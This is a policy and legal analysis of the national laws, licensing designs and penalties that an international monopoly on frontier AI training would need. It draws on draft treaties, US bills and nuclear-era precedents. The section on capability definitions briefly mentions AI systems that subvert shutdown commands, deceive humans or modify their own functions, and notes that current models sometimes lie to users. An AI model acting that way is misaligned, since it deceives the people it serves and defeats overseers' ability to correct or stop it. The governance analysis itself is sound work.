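# National laws and regulators behind an international monopoly on frontier AI development

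## What an exclusive international developer asks of national law

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, train nearly all of them today. Some researchers propose replacing this competition with a legal monopoly, in which states would found an international consortium and allow only it to train frontier models. A treaty could create the consortium and grant it that right, but the companies, data centres and government laboratories that might break the monopoly all operate inside states, where national law determines what they may do.

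*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) offers the plainest version of the idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The consortium would be the world's only advanced AI facility, and nobody else could lawfully train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Signatory states would order cloud-computing providers to prevent larger training runs on their territory, and would verify one another's enforcement. They would also keep a directory of AI chips and refuse to export chips, designs and chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would not be restricted. The consortium would start with models no more capable than existing ones, build more capable ones only if it could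 show the first ones to be safe, and share the benefits among its members.

Much of this presupposes law that nobody has written. The consortium's scientists would sign secrecy agreements on pain of imprisonment, and clauses barring them from similar work after they leave. But only a criminal statute can make breaking such an agreement punishable by prison, and some jurisdictions, including California, refuse to enforce most non-compete clauses. Hausenloy and colleagues say they do not address "the specific legislative strategies and rules" that a ban on large training runs would need. They offer only an order of events, in which the United States and a few other countries impose national moratoria first and a treaty grows out of them. National law would then have to work before any international body existed to support it. They leave open what the national statutes would contain and whether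 they would be lawful and enforceable.

### Training, weights and computation

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training. A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of a text. The computer compares each prediction with the real fragment and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of fragments. Developers then train the model further on dialogue, problems and feedback. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on far less hardware than training took. A law that only forbids training therefore does not cover a stolen or published file.

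The usual measure of a training run's size is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it takes. As a rule of thumb, training needs about six operations per weight per token, or fragment of text. A model with one trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens would need roughly 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick among AI chips, can carry out about 989 trillion half-precision operations a second in theory, and perhaps 40% of that in a real run. At that rate, 35,000 chips would finish the job in about 100 days, and 3,500 chips in about 1,000 days. The total FLOP is the same in both cases, so a regulator enforcing a limit on it has to know how many chips there are, how long they ran and what they were running.

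*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts American AI computing capacity in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips, China's at 231,000, and that of the other G7 countries together at 79,000. It also distinguishes training, a single concentrated expense that does not depend on how many people will use the model, from use, whose cost grows with the number of users in each country. A law on training therefore concerns a few very large sites, while a law on deployment, meaning making a trained model available for use, concerns every country where people use it.

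Computation is only a proxy for what a model can do. Hausenloy and colleagues chose it because chips are physical and easy to find, and because a cap applies to most model designs. They concede that better algorithms will let developers reach a given capability with less computation, so they propose lowering the limit over time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also expects better training data and algorithms to continue progress under a cap, even one set below the amount of computation developers commonly use. A cap fixed in statute would therefore reserve less of the frontier for the consortium each year.

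Cloud computing, the other term in the proposal, means renting computers in another company's data centre over a network. A few firms own most of the large clusters available for rent, which makes them convenient gatekeepers. The customer may be in one country, the provider's head office in a second and the chips in a third, so lawmakers imposing a duty on training runs "within their national jurisdictions" have to specify which location counts. The duty also does not cover developers that own their data centres. Google and Microsoft both rent out computing power and train models, so they would be policing their own training runs.

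### From treaty to statute

A treaty generally creates duties only for the states that join it. If a company in a member state trains a model above the limit, the company has not breached the treaty, but its government may have if it promised to prevent such runs. Other members can then protest, impose sanctions or go to the United Nations Security Council. International criminal law binds individuals directly, for example by prohibiting genocide and war crimes, but nothing comparable exists for computing.

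Pressure between states may also be weak. Finke expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations if signatories have no technical means of shutting down each other's data centres. A prosecutor enforcing a domestic statute can threaten a company with much more than a damaged reputation.

Countries differ in how a treaty enters their own law. In a dualist system, a treaty changes nobody's rights at home until the legislature passes an act. The United Kingdom works this way, with ministers ratifying treaties and Parliament passing the acts. In a monist system, a ratified treaty forms part of domestic law without such an act. The Dutch constitution comes close to this, since published treaty provisions that can bind everyone override conflicting statutes. Many countries mix the two. The United States, for example, gives direct effect to only some treaties.

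The difference probably matters less for a training monopoly than for a treaty on human rights. A clause such as "each party shall prohibit training above the limit" imposes a duty on governments without setting a sentence or appointing a prosecutor. Even courts in monist countries would be unlikely to convict anyone on that basis, because criminal law generally requires a defined offence and penalty in advance. Nearly every member would therefore need an implementing law, a statute that turns the state's promise into duties and offences for people and companies. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that failed to pass one could not use its domestic law to justify the breach, but a company that trained above the limit there would have done nothing illegal at home.

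Such a law must settle details that a treaty can leave vague. It must say whether the offence covers a citizen who rents chips abroad, and whether the operations count towards one total when a developer trains a model in stages or builds on weights that somebody else trained. It must also say whether the prosecutor has to prove that the developer knew the run would cross the limit. Finally, it must name a national authority to administer the treaty at home and deal with the consortium, and say when the authority's inspectors may enter a data centre or demand records.

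The limit would also change over time. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower it as algorithms improve, while Finke envisages raising it in steps once the parties agree that certain conditions hold. If the statute sets the limit, every parliament has to vote on each change, and members will enforce different limits for a while. If a minister or the consortium can change it, the law stays current, but an official or a foreign body then decides what counts as a crime. For withdrawal, Finke suggests four months' notice, partly because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. A domestic ban would not normally lapse when the notice ran out, unless its drafters had tied it to the treaty.

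Taken together, national law would have six jobs:

- It would prohibit reserved training, meaning training that only the consortium may carry out, on rented chips and on chips the developer owns.
- It would license, that is, give official permission for what would otherwise be illegal. The consortium's own site needs such permission, and so may its suppliers and the owners of large clusters that stay below the limit.
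- It would help officials detect violations, through registers, reports and inspections. Hausenloy and colleagues think cloud providers' existing records would suffice at first.
- It would punish companies and their managers, with penalties large enough to outweigh what a frontier model could earn.
- It would bind the government itself. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have money and secrecy, and in some countries, Britain included, a statute does not bind the state unless it says so or clearly implies it.
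- It would regulate the consortium's products. Someone has to decide whether a hospital may use its model, and who pays when the model causes harm. International organisations commonly enjoy immunity from lawsuits, which makes the second question harder than it is for a company.

### Monopoly, ban and joint project

A monopoly forbids large training runs by everyone except one developer, while a ban forbids them entirely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a ban. It lists a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting its restrictions, so the ban could turn into a monopoly. Both need much the same statutes for prohibition, detection and punishment, so experience with bans is relevant to both. Unlike a ban, a monopoly also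 leaves a consortium to license and new frontier products to regulate.

A joint project pools its members' money and chips but leaves rivals free to develop frontier AI. Abecassis and colleagues want a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies outside the United States and China, to build its own frontier models so that its members don't depend on American or Chinese ones. They name CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. They base their case on rising costs, projecting that the leading training run will go from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead explores a partnership of the United States, its allies and leading Western companies, and rejects a joint project with China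 as neither feasible nor desirable.

Projects like these need founding agreements, budgets and security rules, but not a criminal law against competitors, which is the politically and legally difficult part of a monopoly. A government could join the bridge powers' partnership without closing any company's training programme.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

None of the main diplomatic texts of autumn 2026 proposes an exclusive developer. On September 21, leaders of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office published. It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and asks United Nations members to "explore creating an international institution" for standards and verification. Such an institution could check developers' work without training models itself.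 Neither the United States nor China had signed the call at publication.

Two days later the UN Security Council met on AI at France's invitation. According to ABC News' *For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created* (2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed both a pause and any new structure of global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that countries should be free to choose their AI technology, and promoted open-source models. If that position extended to frontier models, it would be hard to reconcile with a monopoly, because the consortium would have to keep their weights secret. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to 尚 and 谭's Xinhua report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). Britain and France argued for common international rules. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also asked for safeguards,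 but warned against concentrating the power of AI in one company or country. Some governments would surely raise the same worry about a single consortium.

The smaller agreements since then rely on national regulators. Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) on November 9. It promises compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, and states that no single state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Ten days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, President Trump said the United States would not allow regulation to "control and stifle" the technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*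 (2026) reported that President Xi called for AI to remain under human control at the same talks.

Britain has the most concrete plan. On November 30 the Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use for good purposes. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to sign it in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). None of the guardrails would take frontier training away from private companies. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Britain also intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, the reverse of the order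 Hausenloy and colleagues had in mind. Campaigners want national action sooner. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, called on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, and to make executives criminally liable for significant harm.

### What evidence there is

No such monopoly is in force anywhere, so the evidence is indirect. Draft treaties and bills supply actual wording, but no court has interpreted it and no company has tried to get round it. Governments have decades of experience with earlier monopolies and arms-control laws in atomic energy, satellites and chemicals, though mostly with physical goods, which can't be copied the way model weights can. Studies of chips and data centres can establish what inspectors could measure, but a method that works with a cooperative owner may fail against one who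 is hiding a training run. Court judgments and trade rulings show what legislatures may do, but they come from disputes about other industries. Product regulation already applies to AI models, but regulators are used to private companies with competitors and have very little experience with a sole developer that their own governments partly own.

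## What draft treaties and bills would prohibit or license

The closest texts to a statute for an exclusive international AI developer are a draft treaty, a campaign group's proposal and two bills in the US Congress. All four would restrict how developers train or release advanced AI, but none would reserve that work for a single body.

### Where each text draws the line

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has the strictest rules on training. Member states would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, an amount of computation that 1,000 H100 chips could perform in about a month at 40% of their theoretical speed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor a report.

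Any further training of a model that predates the agreement would count as post-training, and states would ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. MIRI estimates that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with published weights. Governments can't realistically stop people from running those models, but they might stop anyone from improving them much.

Before a training run could start, the developer's government would have to give the treaty's technical body an estimate of the total FLOP and supervised access to all the training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. They would check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it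 saw worrying abilities. Even the smallest runs covered would have to go through this process, though 16 H100 chips could complete one in about two and a half weeks.

The campaign group ControlAI proposes a threshold ten times higher, at 10^25 FLOP, and would license training runs above it. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, its brief for American lawmakers, would require developers planning such runs to apply for a training licence with a plan for managing risks, including how to shut the system down. Large data centres would need a compute licence. Companies building products on a licensed model would need an application licence naming the intended purposes and sectors. Approval would be automatic for any product substantially similar to an existing one and no more capable. ControlAI would also prohibit certain abilities in models of any size, including surpassing human intelligence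 in general tasks and improving other AI systems. It proposes no specific penalties.

U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, data and weights on request. A developer that refused, or released a model without taking part, would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no limit on training, and because it requires only participation, a company could still release a model that did badly on every test. A court could impose more than the minimum fine, but a full year at the minimum would total only $365 million, less than 6% of the $6.6 billion that Abecassis and colleagues project for the leading training run in 2028.

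The executive branch has instead relied on voluntary review, under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. A developer that declines commits no crime, because a US president can direct federal agencies by order but can't create criminal offences. The review can still work much like a licence, because the federal government buys AI, controls exports and can open investigations, which gives a large developer good reasons to submit its model and wait for the answer. That developer would lack the deadlines, written reasons and rights of appeal that licensing statutes usually provide. A president could use similar pressure to discourage large private training runs while a consortium got started, but the next president could revoke the order.

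The harshest of these texts is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026. The bill would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). It would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

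The penalties in the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act got most of the attention. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary written before the bill was introduced, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Ganglani (2026), in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, explains the corporate penalty as dissolution by a court.

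| Text | Rule on large training runs | Who could train above the line | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, approval above 10^22 | Nobody, apart from special carve-outs | Left to national law |
| ControlAI | Licence above 10^25 FLOP | Any licensed developer | Not specified |
| S. 2938 | No limit, but compulsory testing | Any developer that takes part | At least $1 million a day |
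| Sanders and Casar | Pause from 10^25 FLOP, then charters | Any chartered company, short of superintelligence | Up to 20 years in prison, or dissolution |

Neither bill is close to becoming law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the Sanders and Casar bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, as the U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* did at the end of the previous Congress.

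### What stands between these texts and a monopoly

The two bans would apply to the consortium too. Sanders and Casar want "no person or entity" to develop superintelligence, which would include an international organisation with a data centre in Texas. The organisation might be immune from prosecution, but its conduct would still be unlawful, so an American cloud company that knowingly helped might be liable as an accomplice. The consortium's suppliers would want an explicit exemption before they signed contracts.

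The MIRI draft comes closer to allowing a consortium. Its technical body could authorise training above the limit for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. A consortium's models might qualify, although the United States and China would each have a veto. But the draft's first article commits every member not to develop superintelligence "by any means". The exception could therefore cover a consortium that stopped well short of superintelligence, but a consortium that aimed for it would need an amended treaty.

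Licensing regimes have the opposite problem, because they admit any developer that meets the conditions. ControlAI's training licence and the charters that would follow the Sanders and Casar pause both work this way. *RTFB*, by thezvi, describes an older model law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which likewise combined permits with civil and criminal liability. S. 2938 would also allow multiple developers, although it would have the Department of Energy develop options for government control, including "potential nationalization", if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. Nationalisation would create a single national developer, and Congress would still have to decide whether to share it with other countries.

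### Three legal designs

A legislature that wanted a monopoly could pass a statutory reservation, under which only the consortium may carry out the training the law covers, much as postal laws once reserved letters for a national post office. Everyone could see who held the monopoly, and there would be no rejected applicants to sue because nobody would apply. But if the consortium split, changed its legal form or expelled the country, the exclusive right would stay with the body named in the act until the legislature amended the act. The legislature would also need to create a separate offence to enforce the reservation.

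A legislature could also create a licence that only one applicant can obtain, by adopting something like ControlAI's scheme and requiring the applicant to be an organisation founded by treaty and owned by its member states. The regulator could attach conditions to the organisation's work, inspect it and suspend the licence. Other member states might dislike this, because the country hosting the main data centre could halt a project they had all paid for. Excluded companies would probably sue, arguing that the ownership condition has nothing to do with safety. A later government could end the monopoly by relaxing that condition alone, which critics of monopolies may consider an advantage.

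The remaining design is a general offence with an exemption, in which the law bans reserved training by everyone except the consortium. American nuclear weapons law takes this form. 42 U.S.C. 2122 makes it a crime for anyone to knowingly participate in developing an atomic weapon, except as the law provides for the government's own programme. This design needs the least new drafting, since an added clause could turn a ban like Sanders and Casar's into a monopoly. It also keeps the ban in place if the consortium collapses, which matters to anyone who supports the monopoly on safety grounds. The limits of the exemption are hard to define, because contractors, seconded staff and cloud engineers all need to know whether it covers them. An exempt body also escapes the regulator unless the act adds conditions. The most workable statute would probably combine a general offence with a licence for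 the consortium's own sites.

### A model offence

The core of such a statute, using the 10^25 FLOP line that ControlAI and the Sanders and Casar bill share, might read:

1. A person commits an offence if they carry out reserved training, or cause someone else to do so, and they know that the training is reserved or are aware of a serious risk that it is.
2. Training is reserved if it brings the total computation used to produce a model's weights above 10^25 FLOP. The total includes training by anyone else on whose weights the model builds.
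3. The consortium, and anyone acting within its written authorisation, does not commit the offence.
4. A person who attempts reserved training, or divides training up in order to avoid the limit, is guilty of the same offence.
5. A company is guilty if someone acting for it commits the offence in the course of their work, unless the company had reasonable procedures to prevent this.
6. A guilty person faces up to ten years in prison. A guilty company faces a fine of up to 10% of its group's worldwide revenue or three times the cost of the run, whichever is higher. The court must also order the deletion of the weights or their transfer to the consortium.

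The MIRI draft has a usable definition of a training run: any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters by search or learning methods. This covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, but not prompting, which does not change the weights. The word "cause" covers a manager who orders the run, but would not cover a cloud provider that had no idea what its customer was doing. A gap that is harder to close is that developers can use one model to write training material for another, and it's unclear whether the operations spent on writing count as training.

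MIRI would count operations either as their half-precision equivalent or in the format actually used, whichever gives the higher total, so developers would gain nothing by switching number formats. It would also let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately, for thirty days, if waiting posed a security risk. Since a large training run can last 100 days, suddenly lowering the threshold could make a lawful run criminal partway through. A criminal statute would have to give developers some notice, and perhaps a few days to stop without penalty.

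The mental element in clause 1 is a compromise. S. 2938 requires no mental state, which seems acceptable for its daily fine but harsh for a prison sentence. MIRI's draft provides that unauthorised development beyond its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Between governments, this presumption avoids long arguments about motives. In a criminal trial, it would relieve the prosecution of proving an aim that the accused might truthfully deny, and American courts do not let juries presume intent conclusively. The model offence avoids this problem by making the purpose of the run irrelevant.

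The exemption in clause 3 depends on written authorisation. It would not cover a consortium researcher who used the consortium's chips for a private project, or a contractor who kept working after the contract ended. Legislatures often require the defendant to produce evidence of authorisation, because a prosecutor can't easily prove that no such document exists.

Prosecutors might use the attempt clause more than the main offence, because by the time a run passes 10^25 FLOP, the model they hoped to prevent already exists. A developer that starts a run configured for 2 × 10^25 FLOP has attempted the offence on the first day, and its configuration files, budget and chip bookings would be the evidence. Buying the chips would probably not count as an attempt, because English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory" and American federal courts look for a "substantial step" towards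 the crime.

American federal law generally holds a company responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit, while English law traditionally required the offender to be a senior figure in the company. Clause 5 follows the American rule but adds a defence to encourage companies to meter their own runs. The fine depends on the whole group's revenue so that a parent company cannot limit it by putting the run in a subsidiary with no assets.

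Dissolution, the penalty Sanders and Casar propose, could put the illegal model's weights on the market unless the court deals with them separately. Winding up a company normally means selling its assets to pay its creditors, and here the most valuable assets might be the chips and the model.

Under 42 U.S.C. 2272, anyone who illegally takes part in developing an atomic weapon faces at least 25 years in prison and possibly life. The maximum in Sanders and Casar's bill is 20 years, which they describe as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The same section sets a maximum of ten years for wilfully breaking the rules on nuclear material or running a reactor without a licence, rising to life if the offender meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Clause 6 uses ten years because reserved training is arguably closer to running an unlicensed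 reactor, since the limit covers runs that may turn out harmless.

### Accidental and divided runs

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 400 billion weights on 3.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3.8 × 10^12), or about 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the limit. Faulty chips then corrupt part of the run, so the engineers go back to a saved copy and repeat an eighth of the work, which raises the total to about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP.

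If the repeated operations count, as clause 2 implies, the run is reserved training. The engineers are not guilty unless they knew this or saw a serious risk of it, but they become guilty if they continue after the meter shows them the total. A company could try to avoid liability by not checking its meter, so the statute would need a lesser, civil penalty for failing to keep count. It would also need a duty to stop and report. The MIRI draft has one for governments, which would have to halt any run they discovered above the limit and could let it resume only with the technical body's approval. The draft also requires an advance estimate of the total, which would help a court decide whether a company exceeded the limit by accident.

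Suppose one firm trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and sells the weights to a second firm, which adds 6 × 10^24 more. Neither run exceeds the limit, but the model's training has used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total. A law that limits each run separately would miss this. MIRI's numerical limits apply to single runs, though its approval rule would bring both runs to the inspectors' attention. Under clause 2, the second firm has carried out reserved training, and it is guilty if it knew the first firm's total or saw a serious risk that the combined total would exceed the limit. The first firm is guilty if it arranged to split the training or knowingly helped, but not if it simply sold a lawful model to a stranger.

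If a statute counts earlier training toward its limit, anyone who downloads a lawfully published model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP has only 10^23 FLOP left for adapting it. Many won't know that, because developers often keep their totals secret. The statute would have to require developers to pass on a record of past computation with the weights. It might also need a separate allowance for post-training, as MIRI proposes for older models.

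### Whether capability definitions are too vague

Unlike the model offence, the Sanders and Casar ban depends on what the trained model can do, and its definition of superintelligence has already changed. Their early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The introduced bill, as Stan reports it, covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Today's models already match people at many kinds of work, so the earlier wording might have outlawed products on sale.

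Accounts of the lesser "precursor" abilities differ too. The sponsors' first announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, put systems able to subvert shutdown commands under the ban itself. Roll Call reported that Casar later described a ban on systems that can help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. According to Stan, the bill's official summary treats self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. This difference matters to developers. MIRI points out that current models sometimes lie to their users, so a flat ban on systems capable of deception could cover much of the industry.

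Ganglani objects that such categories are too loose for a law that sends researchers to prison. For example, automated tuning of a model's settings is a weak form of self-improvement. ControlAI's prohibition on AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems is open to the same objection, because programmers routinely use AI to write and test software, including AI software. The ban on superintelligence also gives developers little notice of what is illegal, because they cannot reliably predict before a training run whether the resulting system will beat humans in most domains. The bill's opponents would also ask which humans and which tests should be used for that comparison.

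There are decent replies to the objection that such a crime would be too vague. Criminal law has always used words that require judgement, such as "reckless" and "dangerous", and a requirement of knowledge protects people who honestly misjudge a borderline case. A regulator could also publish specific tests and notify a developer whose model fails them. The crime would then be continuing after the notice, which is clearly defined. But a developer can receive a notice only once the model exists, so this approach can't be used to ban creating one. MIRI would prefer limits based on capability but uses limits on computation because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do.

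A FLOP limit lets developers know in advance what is illegal, but it is imprecise, and MIRI calls its own numbers guesses. It would be sensible to base prison sentences on the amount of computation used, and to use capability tests for orders to pause, change or withdraw a model. A developer who failed a capability test would then face criminal penalties only for defying the resulting order. Free-speech challenges to licensing are a separate constitutional matter.

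### Who would control the regulator

Each of these schemes would give someone the power to approve training runs, change thresholds or shut models down, and a government could abuse that power to protect a favoured developer. ControlAI proposes an independent commission whose members the President nominates and the Senate confirms. They would serve staggered terms, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority. The Sanders and Casar department would be part of the cabinet, so the President could dismiss its head, and its expert board would only advise. ControlAI's model is safer in principle, but staggered terms offer little protection if a president can remove commissioners at will, and President Trump dismissed members of several such bodies in 2025.

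ControlAI also proposes funding the regulator through fees from the companies it oversees, which is how the US Food and Drug Administration gets part of its budget. This works tolerably well when many companies pay. Under a monopoly, only the consortium would pay for a training licence, so a regulator that suspended the consortium would cut off its own income. The regulator would therefore need money from the general budget, or from a levy on data centres and users.

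China is a harder case because the Cyberspace Administration of China, which reviews chatbots before public release, is also an office of the Communist Party's leadership. It can discipline private companies, perhaps faster than an American commission could, but it could hardly refuse a project that the leadership wanted. Other countries would therefore have little reason to trust its approval of a large training run.

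MIRI's proposal would require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP. Each country could then rely on its own officials to refuse the other's dangerous projects, without having to trust that the other's regulator is impartial. A consortium could do the same by letting inspectors from rival members veto runs at one another's sites. But inspectors could block a harmless run for commercial advantage, and they could only refuse runs that somebody had declared to them.

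## Earlier legal monopolies: atomic energy, Euratom and Intelsat

Governments have reserved a technology for a single body before. In 1946 the United States gave a federal commission control of atomic energy. The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, has had exclusive legal rights over nuclear fuel since the late 1950s. For about twenty years, Intelsat, an organisation of governments, was the protected operator of international communications satellites.

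### What the United States reserved in 1946

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission with five members. It gave the Commission ownership of all "fissionable material" in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb or a reactor. The Commission also owned every plant able to make this material in quantity. It was a crime for anyone else to own such a plant, to make the material, or to hold it without permission.

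Researchers could keep small facilities if the Commission thought these could not produce enough material for a bomb "within a reasonable period of time". The exemption depended on what a facility could produce, regardless of how its owner used it. An AI law written this way would apply to the data centre instead of the training run. Developers could no longer avoid it by splitting up a training run, but it would also cover large clusters that only run finished models.

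Congress added further controls to the core prohibition. Miners could dig up uranium freely, but needed a licence to sell or ship it. Manufacturers needed a licence to build equipment for producing fissionable material, and Americans could not "directly or indirectly" engage in such production abroad. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and inventors had to report such inventions, normally within 60 days. The Act also restricted technical data, which raises free-speech questions.

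Private companies still did much of the work. They ran the US Atomic Energy Commission's plants under contracts that required reports and frequent inspections and forbade unauthorised subcontracting. A consortium could employ existing AI companies on similar terms, using their engineers without giving the companies the models.

Wilful violations of the main prohibitions carried up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The maximum rose to twenty years for helping a foreign nation, and to death, if the jury recommended it, for intending to injure the United States. The Commission could also ask a court to stop someone who was about to break the law. For a three-month training run, an early injunction might be more useful than a long prison sentence afterwards. The Act's definition of "person" included federal agencies, so the army needed authorisation too.

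Under Section 8 of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, any part of the Act that conflicted with a treaty the United States later joined would automatically lose its force. In June 1946 the American government had proposed at the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. The Soviet Union rejected this proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, so Section 8 was never needed to make way for it. An AI statute could include the same kind of provision to transfer a national monopoly to a consortium once a treaty took effect.

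### Why Congress gave most of it up

The monopoly on reactors lasted eight years. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes its end mainly to fear of falling behind other countries. Forecasters saw no urgent need for more electricity, but Britain was making progress with civilian reactors, and the Soviet Union might overtake the United States. Commissioner Thomas Murray warned in 1953 that "power hungry countries" would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the race. Companies also told Congress that secrecy made commercial development impossible.

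The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own reactors under renewable licences of up to forty years. The government kept title to the fuel and charged commercial users for it. The Act required the Atomic Energy Commission to issue commercial licences on a non-exclusive basis, and it left antitrust law in force. It also barred the Commission from licensing any company it had reason to believe was "owned, controlled, or dominated" by foreigners. A legislature that copied this clause into an AI statute would disqualify the international consortium.

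Companies were slow to enter the industry, and Walker and Wellock describe how the Commission offered them free research, subsidies and seven years without fuel charges. By August 1955, five companies or groups of companies had announced plans to build plants, more than the Commission had expected. Leading Democrats in Congress were less impressed and wanted the government to build six pilot plants itself, but their bill narrowly failed. In 1957, an industry symposium concluded that quick profits were unlikely for a decade. The original monopoly had probably been easy to enforce partly because few companies could have made money by breaking it.

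The Commission now built weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Walker and Wellock consider these three jobs incompatible within one agency. The Commission approved construction of an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie despite its own safety advisers' reservations, and confidence in its regulation gradually declined. A government that owned a share of an AI consortium and licensed the consortium's training runs would face a similar conflict. The Commission at least had a congressional committee devoted to overseeing it, whereas a consortium might answer to dozens of governments with different interests.

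The US government next gave up its exclusive ownership of nuclear fuel. In 1954 Congress had declared government title to the material "essential to the common defense and security". Ten years later President Lyndon Johnson, in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964), called the requirement "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". By then a New Jersey utility had ordered a reactor because it expected the plant to compete with coal and oil without a subsidy. The new law allowed companies to own their fuel and required them to do so from mid-1973.

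The U.S. *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) left intact the Atomic Energy Commission's powers to regulate the material, the plants and their exports. Ownership had mattered less than Congress once believed, because licences and inspections could provide most of the same control. The founders of an AI consortium might spend less effort on who owns model weights and more on who may possess them.

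The most dangerous activities remained reserved for the government for much longer. Private manufacture of atomic weapons is still a crime. The 1954 Act allowed private licences for enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that splits most easily, but in practice enrichment remained a government business until the United States sold its enrichment company in 1998.

### Euratom's rights on paper

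Unlike the United States, which kept its monopoly national, the six founders of Euratom gave theirs to an international body. The European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives a Supply Agency the exclusive right to conclude contracts for supplying ores, source materials such as natural uranium, and special fissile materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, whether they come from inside or outside the Community. Producers in member states must normally offer their output to the Agency before they use, transfer or store it. The Agency must treat users equally and, in a shortage, share supplies in proportion to their orders.

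The Community also owns special fissile materials, but its ownership is mostly a matter of accounting. The Euratom treaty gives whoever lawfully holds the materials an "unlimited right of use and consumption", and the holder takes any gain or loss in their value. The Community's ownership covers only material under Euratom's safeguards, which exclude material meant for defence.

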